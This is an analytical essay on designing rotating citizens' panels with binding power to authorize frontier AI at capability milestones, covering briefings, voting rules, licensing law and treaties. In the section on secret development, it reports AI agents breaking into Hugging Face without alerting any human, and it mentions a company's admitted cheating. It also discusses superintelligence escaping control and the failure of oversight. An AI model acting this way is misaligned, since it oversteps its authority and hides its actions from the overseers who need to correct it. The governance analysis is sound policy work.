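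The organisers left out how the technology works because they regarded the members' expertise as "social and human, not technological". The members seem to have wanted to learn more about it. In the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *Une vision citoyenne sur l’intelligence artificielle au sein de l’Union européenne*, the French version of the panel's report, they wrote that people need to understand where an AI system's data comes from and how the system learns. They also described a wide gap between their knowledge and how fast AI was spreading. One member abstained on a message he agreed with because he had felt barely able to join the debate.

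The Snohomish assembly also lasted three weekends, or roughly 40 hours according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*. Organisers sent 15,000 letters and seated 40 residents, according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives the number as 40, but KNKX and Sanford (2026), in *Cascade PBS reporting prompts “Civic Assembly” in Snohomish County*, both give 29. Perhaps some members left early. That would matter for a standing body, because losing 11 of 40 members would undo much of the balancing.

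At the start, some members did not know what a large language model was, while others worked in AI. By the third weekend, a software engineer was giving more thought to AI's social effects, and an opponent of AI had come to see its value for translation. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. These are good signs that people were listening to one another, but not measures of how well members understood the evidence. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* lists the evaluator as FIDE North America, which also advised on the assembly's design.

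Several other panels have discussed AI recently:

- In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered that state's law on automated decisions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.
- The following month, a Swiss assembly met for four full days and produced proposals for political authorities, which EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents alongside a survey of 734 residents.
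- The same month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were warier about medicine and finance.

These panels dealt mostly with how chatbots should behave, how a county should use AI, or what AI future people want. No panel had to decide whether a safety test was sound, choose between experts whose estimates of catastrophic risk differed 200-fold, or take responsibility for a binding decision. Members of a standing panel would have months instead of a weekend, and would probably learn much more. The results so far show that lay people can discuss AI intelligently after fairly little preparation, but they don't show whether lay people could judge the evidence on frontier risk.

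Learning also seems to make people more favourable to AI. In Belgium, average trust in it rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and worry fell from 3.5 to 2.8. In Meta's forum, the share of Americans who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and it also rose in the other three countries. Stanford CDDRL's publications page *Science and Technology* summarises a controlled experiment by Arnesen and colleagues in which people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of them.

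There are at least two possible explanations. Information may have corrected exaggerated fears, or the briefings may have dwelt on useful applications. A briefing about how safeguards fail could easily have the opposite effect. Before each review, the organisers could try the material on a separate random sample and publish which way it moved opinion. If the shift was large, critics could examine the passages that caused it, though a large shift would not prove bias.

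### Who prepares the briefing

Petit and Oleart observed every session of the Belgian panel, and in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) they argue that the organisers steered it towards existing policy. Instead of an introductory briefing, members received a list of books and films, including a book by Microsoft's president and episodes of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, but none came from the trade unions or digital-rights groups that were then criticising the EU's AI law. The organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" what they considered excessive criticism of AI among members. Missions Publiques lists a Microsoft representative on the committee that oversaw the process.

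A European Commission panel on virtual worlds in 2023 had similar problems. Its 150 members submitted questions to experts, who answered them at the end of the first weekend, while an improvised theatre troupe gave comic answers. Organisers also showed a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view. During the last weekend, one member was still asking what the metaverse was.

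The Belgian organisers saw their results differently, stressing in a statement carried by Press Club Brussels that members' worries about deepfakes and the environment went beyond what EU policy covered. This suggests that the panel did not simply repeat official policy. No second panel heard different witnesses, so it is hard to know how much the choice of speakers changed the conclusions. Changing the speakers was still a serious fault, because the organisers did it in response to the opinions that members had formed.

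Snohomish had the opposite problem. The county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, and several members complained that they could not question the people they were writing policy for. A councillor had recommended sending the county's IT staff. Facilitators also kept steering members who wanted to discuss data centres' environmental effects back to the county's own use of AI. Those members wrote their proposals in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to include them in an appendix. In an AI review, the developer's engineers would have to appear, since nobody else would know the system as well, but their critics should question them in front of the members.

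Outside review of the briefing helps to some extent. For the forum on AI agents, which involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing for accuracy and balance. But reviewers can correct a misleading paragraph more easily than they can notice that a whole subject is missing. An AI panel could have the developer and its strongest critics each write part of the briefing and comment on the other's part. Members should also be able to call witnesses without the staff's consent. Once hearings begin, only a vote of the members should remove a speaker, and the staff should publish the names of any witnesses they turned down.

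### Evidence that cannot be public

Some of the most important evidence would be secret, for good reasons. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might contain useful instructions, and a full account of a developer's security could help thieves. Companies also want to keep some findings from competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. They would be tempted to call embarrassing results secrets as well.

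The certifier should see all of this, but it is less clear how much the members should see. If each of 300 members had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%. With a committee of 12, it would be about 1.2%. The panel could draw such a committee by lot from its members. The committee would read the full evidence with the certifier's help and tell the other 288 members whether the public summary was fair. Those members would have to trust the committee, which is a small version of the blind deference that Lafont objects to, but they would at least be trusting people who had nothing to gain from approval.

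American criminal courts offer a partial precedent. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge can replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant can still get a fair trial, and jurors don't need a security clearance to see classified material. But a criminal trial usually concerns one person's past actions, while an AI panel would hear about weapons methods and weaknesses that were still dangerous.

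A developer should have to justify each redaction to the certifier, and redactions should expire unless the developer renews them. If a company refuses to show evidence of a safeguard even to the committee, the panel should treat the safeguard as unproven. Otherwise, companies could ask members to approve a system based on claims that no member had been able to examine.

### Using AI to brief the members

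The evidence for one review could run to thousands of pages, so staff would want AI to help members with it. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) distinguish uses of AI that strengthen people's ability to deliberate from uses that replace it. They approve of using AI to turn dense documents into podcasts or videos, and to point out when an emerging consensus has ignored a strong objection. They warn against AI that gives members ready-made conclusions or weighs competing views for them.

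The distinction is useful, but some tasks are hard to place. Chwalisz and colleagues list filtering and ranking members' questions for experts among the helpful uses, but the ranking determines which questions the experts have time to answer. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, points out that ranking systems are not neutral and may place an important comment low because it lacks the most common keywords. Weinberg lists explanations adapted to each person's background as a potential benefit, but warns that members who receive different material may argue from different facts. In an AI review, all members should get the same core text and have access to any simpler version.

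Automatic summaries also tend to lose unusual opinions and exaggerate agreement. The Belgian organisers tried them on some of their panel's discussions. Recordings from laptops on the tables were too poor to use reliably, but with proper microphones the summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes, with a few details missing. Petit and Oleart describe the transcription as unsuccessful, possibly because of the laptop recordings. The organisers' comparison could also have missed anything the facilitators had overlooked. Asking the speakers whether the summaries represented what they had said would have been a better test, and is close to what Weinberg recommends.

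The supplier of AI tools is a bigger problem for an AI panel than for most assemblies, because the company whose model briefs the members may also be the one asking for permission. Research on deliberation has some of this overlap too. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta's AI experts are working with the lab on using AI to identify themes in discussions and support exchanges with experts. Weinberg says there is no established standard for certifying AI tools used in deliberation, and that public bodies often lack the staff to check what they buy.

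Conversations with a language model can change people's political views even when nobody has told the model to persuade them. The secretariat should therefore use models that neither the applicant nor its competitors control, and let outside researchers inspect the models' instructions. Members would probably ask chatbots questions at home even if the rules forbade it, and some of those chatbots would belong to the developer under review. Asking members to bring the answers to a session, where witnesses from both sides could correct them, would be more practical than a ban.

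At later milestones, AI systems might understand the technical evidence better than any human witness. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines whether such systems could legitimately govern. It discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people can accept an authority whose reasoning they do not follow, provided its directives help them act on reasons they already have. They can judge the authority by its record, but only if they can assess its performance independently. The same condition would apply to an AI system that advised a panel. Rost also warns that normally independent checks begin to fail together when they all depend on people's ability to oversee a far more capable system. A second human certifier might then add little, and the panel would have good reason to refuse approval until oversight improved.

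### What one panel can leave for the next

Members of the Snohomish assembly saw that their work would go out of date. They recommended a "human oversight board" of independent specialists, residents and county employees, which would classify AI systems by risk and decide how to audit them. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, they also wanted regular reports and continuing discussions with residents. A standing AI panel would provide that continuity if it kept its knowledge when members left.

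Overlapping terms are the simplest way to preserve that knowledge, although with two-year terms and a milestone every nine months, more than a third of members would be new each time. Those who remained could explain why the panel had distrusted a particular test, or which witness had avoided a question. But their accounts could be wrong, because people remember the arguments that persuaded them better than the ones that did not. Former members who voted on the losing side should therefore take part in the handover too.

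Belgium tried a brief handover, in which four people from earlier panels met the new members on their first day. Petit and Oleart regard the meeting mainly as a way to lend credibility to the format. It may still have reassured nervous newcomers, but a useful handover would deal more with the previous decision than with what membership is like. Stanford's lab has planned calls to tell participants in all of Meta's forums since 2022 what the company did with their views. An AI panel could use similar calls to ask former members whether a developer's later conduct matched what it had told them.

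A permanent secretariat would keep the records, schedule witnesses and teach new members how the process works. If panels wrote down their reasons, a new panel could check the staff's account of earlier decisions. For each condition it attached, a panel could record the danger, the evidence it relied on, how many members disagreed and why, and what would justify lifting the condition. For instance, a panel might require human approval before a system changed its own code because of a single failed test. If the developer later passed that test, the next panel would know that the original reason no longer applied.

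The file should also include forecasts that someone can check. At each review, witnesses would give probabilities for events due before the next one, and the certifier would score them afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. In this invented example, the developer's witness and an outside researcher each made three forecasts:

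| Event before the next milestone | Developer's witness | Outside researcher | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious accident | 10% | 60% | Happened |
| The system exceeds its predicted ability | 20% | 50% | Did not happen |
| The developer meets every reporting deadline | 95% | 70% | Happened |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.17 | |

The researcher did better only because of the accident, since the developer's witness scored better on the other two events. Three forecasts are far too few to show who is reliable, so the certifier would need dozens of questions. It should choose them itself so that witnesses can't pick easy ones.

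Scores are least helpful for judging the risk of catastrophe, which is the question that matters most. If one witness puts that risk at 0.1% a stage and another at 20%, a safe stage is only 1.25 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. Even after six safe stages, the ratio would be about 3.8. If the higher estimate were right, the chance of a catastrophe during those six stages would be about 74%, so nobody should wait for the scores to settle the disagreement. Members could at least use forecasts of smaller events, such as how often monitoring fails, to see which witnesses understood the systems well.

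### Inexperience and capture

Under all these arrangements, new members have to rely on staff and witnesses who know far more than they do. But if members stay long enough to challenge the staff, companies also have time to cultivate them, and they may come to see the subject as the experts do. Even without a bribe, a member who has met a developer's safety chief at 12 hearings, and found them honest and likeable each time, may feel awkward voting against them.

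The closest evidence on inexperience comes from American state legislatures. In the early 1990s, 21 states adopted limits on how long legislators could serve, though courts or legislators later overturned some of them. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of legislators in all 50 states. Where limits applied, governors and the civil service had more influence over legislation, and party leaders and committee chairs had less. The limits had almost no effect on what kinds of people won seats. Other research has found mixed results on whether lobbyists gained power.

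In *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, Fouirnaies and Hall (2022) found that legislators in states with term limits sponsored fewer bills, did less on committees and missed more votes when they could no longer run for re-election. Panel members might also put in less effort, since they could never stand for re-election.

The comparison fails in several ways. Some state legislators who reach their limit are probably looking for their next office, whereas most panel members would return to their old jobs. Legislators also handle everything from prisons to school budgets, while the panel would have one subject and trained facilitators. A panel has no party leaders or committee chairs to lose influence. The shift of power to officials is more likely to happen with a panel too, and might be larger because members would serve for less time. Michigan's original limits allowed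 six years in its lower house, three times as long as the two-year terms that look reasonable for an AI panel.

The secretariat and the certifier would be best placed to gain that power. The panel could protect itself by giving senior staff fixed terms and barring them from working for AI companies for some years afterwards. Former members could help appoint these staff and hear complaints about biased briefings, much as Bouricius's Oversight Council would. Two small research teams, each free to criticise the other's briefings, would cost more than one but would help newcomers notice doubtful claims.

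To limit lobbying, members should have no private contact with companies or campaign groups during their terms, and the secretariat should publish every approach anyone makes to them. Members should also declare investments in AI and accept no job in the industry for several years after leaving. These rules would make direct influence harder, but they would do little to stop members from gradually coming to think like the experts. Giving the final vote to a fresh panel would do more to prevent this. The two-year members could present the file and answer questions in open session, then leave before the fresh panel began its discussion.

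## How the body would decide and what its decision would bind

After the hearings, the panel could approve the next stage of development, approve it with conditions, or reject it. The voting rule would affect which option the panel chose, and the law would determine whether the developer had to obey the decision.

### Voting on three options

Suppose 40 members of a 100-person panel want to approve the stage outright, 25 would approve it only with conditions, and 35 want to refuse. If each member casts one vote and the option with the most votes wins, the developer gets unconditional approval even though 60 members oppose it.

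Two votes in sequence would avoid this. Members would first decide whether to attach the conditions. The 35 opponents would probably support them, since a restricted system should worry them less than an unrestricted one, and the conditions would pass by 60 to 40. The panel would then vote on the stage with the conditions attached, and the stage would pass by 65 to 35. Opponents might push for conditions that no developer could meet, but this would be harder if members could only choose among conditions drafted in advance.

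Under a two-thirds rule, the same package would fail by two votes, although only 35 members wanted to refuse. Such a rule may be right for a step nobody could undo. For a stage the government could reverse within months, a simple majority seems enough. The 75 to 80% threshold that ordinary assemblies look for would let 26 members, or even 21, block every stage.

### Decisions that change by chance

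Rotation creates a further difficulty, because two panels drawn from the same public can disagree by luck alone. Suppose 52% of the public would approve a stage after deliberating on it. A random panel of 100 would then have a 62% chance of approving it by simple majority and a 38% chance of refusing, counting a 50–50 tie as a refusal. Two panels reach opposite decisions if the first approves and the second refuses, or the reverse, so the probability is

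2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.47

The panels would disagree about 47% of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses. If 60% of the public would approve, the panels would disagree only about 5% of the time.

| Support among an informed public | Simple majority: one panel approves | Simple majority: two panels disagree | Two-thirds: one panel approves | Two-thirds: two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
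| 52% | 62% | 47% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 97% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 67% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 55% | 50% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 97% | 5% |

The two-thirds rule only moves the problem to a different level of support, and lawmakers cannot know in advance how close informed opinion will be to the threshold they choose. Making panels larger reduces disagreement between them only slowly. At 52% support, two panels of 400 deciding by simple majority would disagree 35% of the time, and two panels of 1,000 would disagree about 19% of the time.

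These figures assume that everyone drawn agrees to serve, that members vote independently, and that both panels hear the same evidence while public opinion doesn't change. Quotas would make the panels a little more alike, while persuasive members would make them less alike. At 60% support, two panels would disagree 17% of the time instead of 5% if discussion raised support by five points in half of all panels and lowered it by five points in the rest.

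When public support is at 52%, a reversal is no great injustice, since nearly half the public would be disappointed either way. But it makes planning difficult and gives a developer that narrowly lost a good reason to apply again. Allowing a refused stage to return only with new evidence would not entirely prevent repeat applications, because a developer can nearly always find some. Lawmakers could also require 60 votes out of 100 to overturn a refusal. With that threshold, if support stayed at 52%, a second panel would overturn the refusal 7% of the time instead of 62%. If the new evidence had raised support to 65%, the panel would overturn it about seven times in eight.

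This rule would also protect mistaken refusals, which is a reason to keep the margin modest. The rule should not protect approvals in the same way. If new evidence shows that an approved system is dangerous, an ordinary majority should be enough to stop it.

### From advice to binding power

The body's vote achieves little if the developer can ignore it. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) grade how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process, using a scale modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

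| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company or government decides alone |
| 1 | A democratic process gives advice, which the authority interprets as it likes |
| 2 | The process produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules agreed beforehand |
| 3 | The decision binds the authority, which has no veto |
| 4 | A binding process also starts automatically under stated conditions |
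| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

The standing assemblies in Paris, Brussels and East Belgium are all close to level 1. A body that reviewed AI at every capability milestone would be at level 4, because the certifier's finding would start the review and the vote would be final. Ovadya and colleagues mention a level 3 decision that binds only until a model passes a particular benchmark, which is very close to renewed authorization.

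The scale measures only the transfer of power. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts should stay on the company's platforms, reaches level 4 for those rulings, though it isn't designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, and warn that moving up the scale too early could bind an authority to a badly made decision. They also ask whether the authority can legally and technically bind itself. Most proposals for citizens' bodies on AI are weak on this point.

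### A council that chooses constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. A model's constitution sets out the values and rules that its developer trains it to follow. The Council's 100 members, drawn by lot, would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions but not write any. Developers, research groups, and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would screen the submissions and evaluate how models trained under each constitution behave.

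The Council's choice would have force because the federal government would buy AI only from companies that had adopted one of the three. A developer could refuse and give up its federal contracts. Frazier expects few to refuse, partly because large firms and other customers might come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

Each constitution would last two years, after which the next Council could keep, amend or replace it. If AI capabilities changed so much that a constitution no longer worked, CAISI could recall the Council early and suggest amendments. Fixed dates with optional early recall are close to what seems the best timetable for an AI panel. But because CAISI is a federal body, it might never use the recall under a government that wanted no interruption.

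The larger difference is that the Council's members would renew the rules for how models behave, while developers would stay free to build more capable ones. If a company trained a system well past the next milestone and used it only internally, the Council would have nothing to vote on.

The government could also support an authorization body by refusing to buy from any developer that had passed a milestone without approval. This would need no licensing law, so it could start sooner. But a company with $2 billion of federal sales that expected to earn $20 billion from its next system would probably go ahead without approval. The threat would be weakest at the later milestones, when a system might be worth the most.

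### Landemore's plans for companies and the world

Hélène Landemore has made several proposals for citizens' bodies on AI. In *We need to democratize AI*, she and Tasioulas argue that citizens' assemblies should hold AI companies to account. They discuss OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, only for the company to reinstate him days later. They attribute the reversal partly to the board's lack of legitimacy, since it answered to nobody and barely explained itself.

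The episode is a warning because the board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and still lost. But a lack of legitimacy may not have been the main reason it lost. Investors and employees who wanted Altman back could pressure the board, and a citizens' assembly would have faced the same pressure. An assembly that got its powers from a company's rules would also be weak because whoever controlled the company could usually change those rules.

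Companies' public exercises so far have transferred much less power. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause of the result to train a model it released. Even a complete constitution of this kind informs only parts of reinforcement learning, according to *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*.

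For the world as a whole, Landemore proposed in August 2026 to proceed in three tiers:

1. AI models consult a large share of humanity and produce a draft global constitution for AI within months.
2. Participants from around the world discuss it with one another online, helped by AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies meet, with referendums where possible, and a global citizens' assembly ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier results.

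Landemore starts with AI models because their developers can reach about a billion people at once and a slower process might finish too late. She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and cites an Economist investigation that found AI models often have more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries surveyed. Weinberg adds that democratic institutions cannot yet govern deliberation run with AI. The later tiers are supposed to correct such faults, though the first draft would frame what they discuss.

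The finished constitution would bind much as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments could cite it, and countries that ignored it might lose face. Landemore also suggests excluding such countries from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for buying chips. The threat to withhold chips could be powerful, but the governments that control the supply would have to carry it out, and the constitution is meant to restrain some of them.

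In early 2024, Landemore also described plans to launch a permanent global citizens' assembly at a United Nations summit that September, as a continuing part of AI governance. Her 2026 plan still asks the UN to convene a global assembly. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to feed into international AI governance. These assemblies could give people in countries without a large AI industry a voice, but under the plans so far the assemblies would only advise.

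### A witness to a mutual slowdown

Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a global assembly in September 2026. They describe the AI race as a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will cooperate will go after the hare.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two developers. Racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, a developer should slow down when

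10p > 4

or when p is above 40%. Trust is harder to achieve with more rivals. If a developer has six, and the slowdown works only if all of them take part, an 85% chance for each gives only a 38% chance that all six will. The developer should then race, although every rival is probably willing to cooperate. If a reliable witness raised its confidence in each rival to 90%, the combined chance would be 53% and it should slow down.

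Landemore and Tang argue that inspectors cannot reassure a rival government if developers hire them and set the thresholds they apply. They propose an assembly that represents the world's population and is independent of developers and governments. Its members could not inspect a data centre, so they would still depend on technical inspectors. An assembly might be more useful for judging whether a breach was serious enough to release everyone else from their promises. The US and Chinese governments would each have to believe that members from the other country could speak freely, which may be difficult.

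The argument also depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 12 instead of 4, each side would race even if it trusted the other completely. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, which a witness cannot solve without penalties. Landemore and Tang reject that description because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Many researchers would agree, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage from superintelligence might not.

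Ovadya and colleagues did not grade these proposals, so the levels below are approximate.

| Proposal | What would give it force | Level | Renewed authorization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's council | Federal contracts | 3, for what the government buys | Only of the rules for models' behaviour |
| Assemblies for companies (Landemore and Tasioulas) | The company's own rules, or a law | Depends on those rules | Possible, if the rules required a vote at each milestone |
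| Three-tier consultation (Landemore) | Reputation, access to research and chips | 1 | No, though later tiers could revise earlier ones |
| Permanent global assembly (Landemore) | Recognition by the UN | 1 | No |
| Global witness (Landemore and Tang) | Rivals' trust in its findings | 1, unless the parties agreed to obey it | Not by itself |
| Standing authorization body | A licensing law | 4 | Yes |

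### What happened to advice in France

One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies with authority to set binding goals for AI, and cites the "binding climate recommendations" of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate as a precedent, but those recommendations were not binding. In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found that the authorities had implemented 20% of the proposals as written and 51% in a modified form, and had not implemented the other 29%.

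Averchenkova and colleagues consider this effect larger than people generally assume. Some of the proposals had not been part of established political debate before the Convention, so the government probably would not have adopted all of them without it. Detailed proposals did better than vague ones, which supports giving an AI panel help with drafting.

The results are less encouraging for a body that has to say no. The government preferred proposals based on incentives to those based on regulation, and refusing to let a company train its next system is a strict form of regulation. Modifying a proposal about AI can also defeat its purpose. A government that adopts a smaller subsidy than the citizens wanted has still done part of what they asked. But if a panel required human approval before a system changed its own code, and the government required only that the changes be reported afterwards,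 the system could do what the panel had meant to prevent.

Advice could still slow development if the government had to answer it in public. Starting with advisory votes would require little, and lawmakers could learn how well panels judge the evidence before making their votes binding. Ovadya and colleagues' level 2 is an intermediate step, in which a refusal stands unless ministers override it by a fixed procedure. But an advisory vote is not an authorization, because the developer can proceed without it.

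### Putting a vote into a licensing law

The panel's refusal would bind developers only if a law barred them from going beyond a milestone without a licence and made the panel's approval a condition of getting one. The United States came close to licensing in 2026, but without involving citizens and largely without published rules.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order that was supposed to create a voluntary testing programme for frontier models, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it created a compulsory system of preapproval. That month the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's newest model, Fable, because of security fears. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind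 of process to become the long-term default.

The administration reportedly finalised a framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, outsiders still did not know which models were covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests that the administration is pursuing a feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. It also reports that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though in a different way.

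These events show that a government can stop the release of a model quickly. A citizens' panel could improve on the administration's approach, because its milestones would be public and its members would have no quarrel with a particular company. But the American interventions concerned release and access. A panel would also need power over training and over a developer's use of its own systems, and Congress would probably have to pass a new law to grant that power.

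The law would have to withstand challenges in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights, the numbers a model learns in training, count as speech under the US Constitution, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. American courts have generally allowed permit requirements for speech only with safeguards such as short deadlines and quick review by a judge. A four-month review would be hard to defend if courts decided that weights were speech.

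The Constitution also requires officials with significant federal power to be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department, so selection by lottery alone would not be enough. Congress might get round this by having a department head formally appoint the people selected, or issue the licences the panel voted for, but it is hard to predict whether judges would accept either arrangement. Countries with different constitutions would not have this problem.

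Judges would also need the panel's reasons in order to review its decision. Criminal juries decide without giving reasons, but a company that has lost permission for a system worth billions will want to know why. The panel could keep its ballots secret and publish a statement of reasons agreed by the majority. A court could then check whether the certifier followed its own procedure and whether the panel stayed within its powers. It should not review whether the members were right to reject a 2% risk, because that would transfer the decision to the judge.

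### What a vote would cover

The law would have to say whether the panel was voting on a company or on a level of capability. If the panel approved a level for everyone, a careless developer could proceed without review once a careful one had been approved. If it voted on each company separately, six developers could need six reviews at every milestone. The panel would probably do better to approve a level on stated conditions and have the certifier check that each later developer met them. A refusal would then stop every developer at that level, which would also make it harder for a government to use the panel against a company it disliked.

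The body should give separate permissions for training a system, using it internally, selling access to it and publishing its weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Publishing the weights of a system at a new milestone should therefore require the larger panel and the two-thirds majority suited to irreversible steps.

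### Refusing while other countries continue

A national panel could bind only developers within its country's reach. RANE argues that American limits on the release and export of frontier models could slow US innovation and help Chinese competitors, and critics would raise the same objection to a panel with a veto. If domestic companies led their foreign rivals by eight months and each review stopped development for four months, two reviews would erase the lead and a third would put the country behind. A cap set in advance would reduce this loss because developers could keep working below it during a review, but a refusal would still set them back by as long as it lasted.

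Ovadya and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that democratic processes need not be slow, and that applying them to AI shows the value of the system democratic countries want to protect. This is a fair answer to a complaint about procedure, but it does not help a panel that refuses approval on time and for good reasons if a foreign developer then builds the same thing.

How much a national refusal achieves depends on the danger. If the danger is an accident in a domestic data centre, refusing prevents it. If the panel fears that a system will displace office workers, it can keep the system out of domestic offices, though firms abroad may then undercut domestic ones. If it fears that superintelligence will escape human control, refusing only postpones the danger until someone else builds the system. The extra months could still help safety research, and rivals that copy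 the leader's methods might slow down too.

A refusal can also cover only some AI systems. In a Japanese television interview summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang wants safe and useful tools such as translation to keep accelerating, and would move computing power to them from systems that nobody understands. A country that did this would give up less than one that halted all AI development, though its companies would still fall behind in the most general systems.

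If several countries had panels, the rule for combining their decisions would matter a good deal. Suppose three countries lead in AI, and each panel has an independent 90% chance of deciding correctly. If each panel binds only its own country, a dangerous stage stays unbuilt only when all three refuse, which happens 73% of the time. If a treaty required all three to approve before any country could proceed, a dangerous stage would go ahead only if all three were wrong, which happens 0.1% of the time. But a stage that deserved approval would then get through only 73% of the time. This trade-off looks good for an irreversible step. The panels would share much of their evidence, though, so their errors would be less independent than assumed here.

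Renewed authorization could make a treaty harder to reach, because a foreign government that agreed to stop would worry that the next panel might vote to resume. The treaty should therefore set minimum restrictions that no national panel could relax. A panel could still be stricter at home, and the countries could raise the common limit together. Governments without citizens' panels could also join. China, for example, would need to accept inspections of its developers but would not need to set up a panel.

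Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, uses the Montreal Protocol as a model. Tang argues that under voluntary promises alone, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Companies that used chemicals harmful to the ozone layer switched only after the treaty had set a date for ending their use. The comparison offers some encouragement for shared deadlines, but refrigerator makers could switch chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. A developer told to stop short of superintelligence has no equivalent product to sell.

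### Secret development

A developer that expected a refusal might train its system without telling the certifier. Suppose secret training would earn it $10 billion, and that if it is caught it loses this gain and pays a fine. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed

(0.75 × $10 billion) / 0.25 = $30 billion

before cheating stopped being worthwhile. With a 75% chance of detection, a fine of about $3.3 billion would be enough. Few companies could pay $30 billion, so better detection would usually deter more than larger fines. The calculation also leaves out any harm to the public, which no fine could undo if it were catastrophic.

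Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide completely. The law could require data-centre operators and chip suppliers to ask for a valid licence before supplying very large amounts, and hold them liable if they did not. Unlicensed development would be harder to detect if developers needed less computing power to reach a given level of capability, or if they improved an existing system without a large new training run.

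Companies cannot be expected to report every breach themselves. Tang writes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents were involved in breaking into Hugging Face, and none tried to notify a human. In its report on the incident, OpenAI admitted earlier cheating, which Tang says had stayed hidden because it had harmed no outside company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and Altman made the same promise. Such access would help the certifier considerably, but only if the law required it and let the evaluators report to someone other than the company.

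Employees could also reveal secret training. More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies have called on the US government to support an international slowdown, so some of them might report it if the law protected them and gave them a place to do so.

Governments could also develop systems in secret. A licensing law that exempted military projects would leave out some of the most dangerous uses of AI and give companies a reason to describe their work as military. The certifier could use inspectors with security clearance to examine such projects and brief a small committee of members. A government determined to hide a project from its citizens would probably succeed for a while, and foreign inspectors might be the only people with both the motive and the means to find it.

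### Ignoring or abolishing the body

A government that disliked a refusal could declare an emergency, decline to prosecute the developer, or cut the certifier's budget so that it never certified that a developer had reached a milestone. Courts could deal with some of this if the law let others, such as former panel members and competitors, bring a case when ministers did nothing. Competitors would have the money and the motive to sue a rival that had ignored a refusal. The duty on data centres and chip suppliers would also help, because it would not depend on one minister's willingness to act.

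Emergencies need their own rule. Xiyue's suggestion that an assembly should set the limits of emergency action in advance could apply to approvals as well as halts. For example, a government might be able to authorize one system for 90 days during a war, and the authorization would then lapse unless the panel confirmed it. The time limit would offer little protection if nobody could later withdraw the system, so the power should not extend to irreversible steps.

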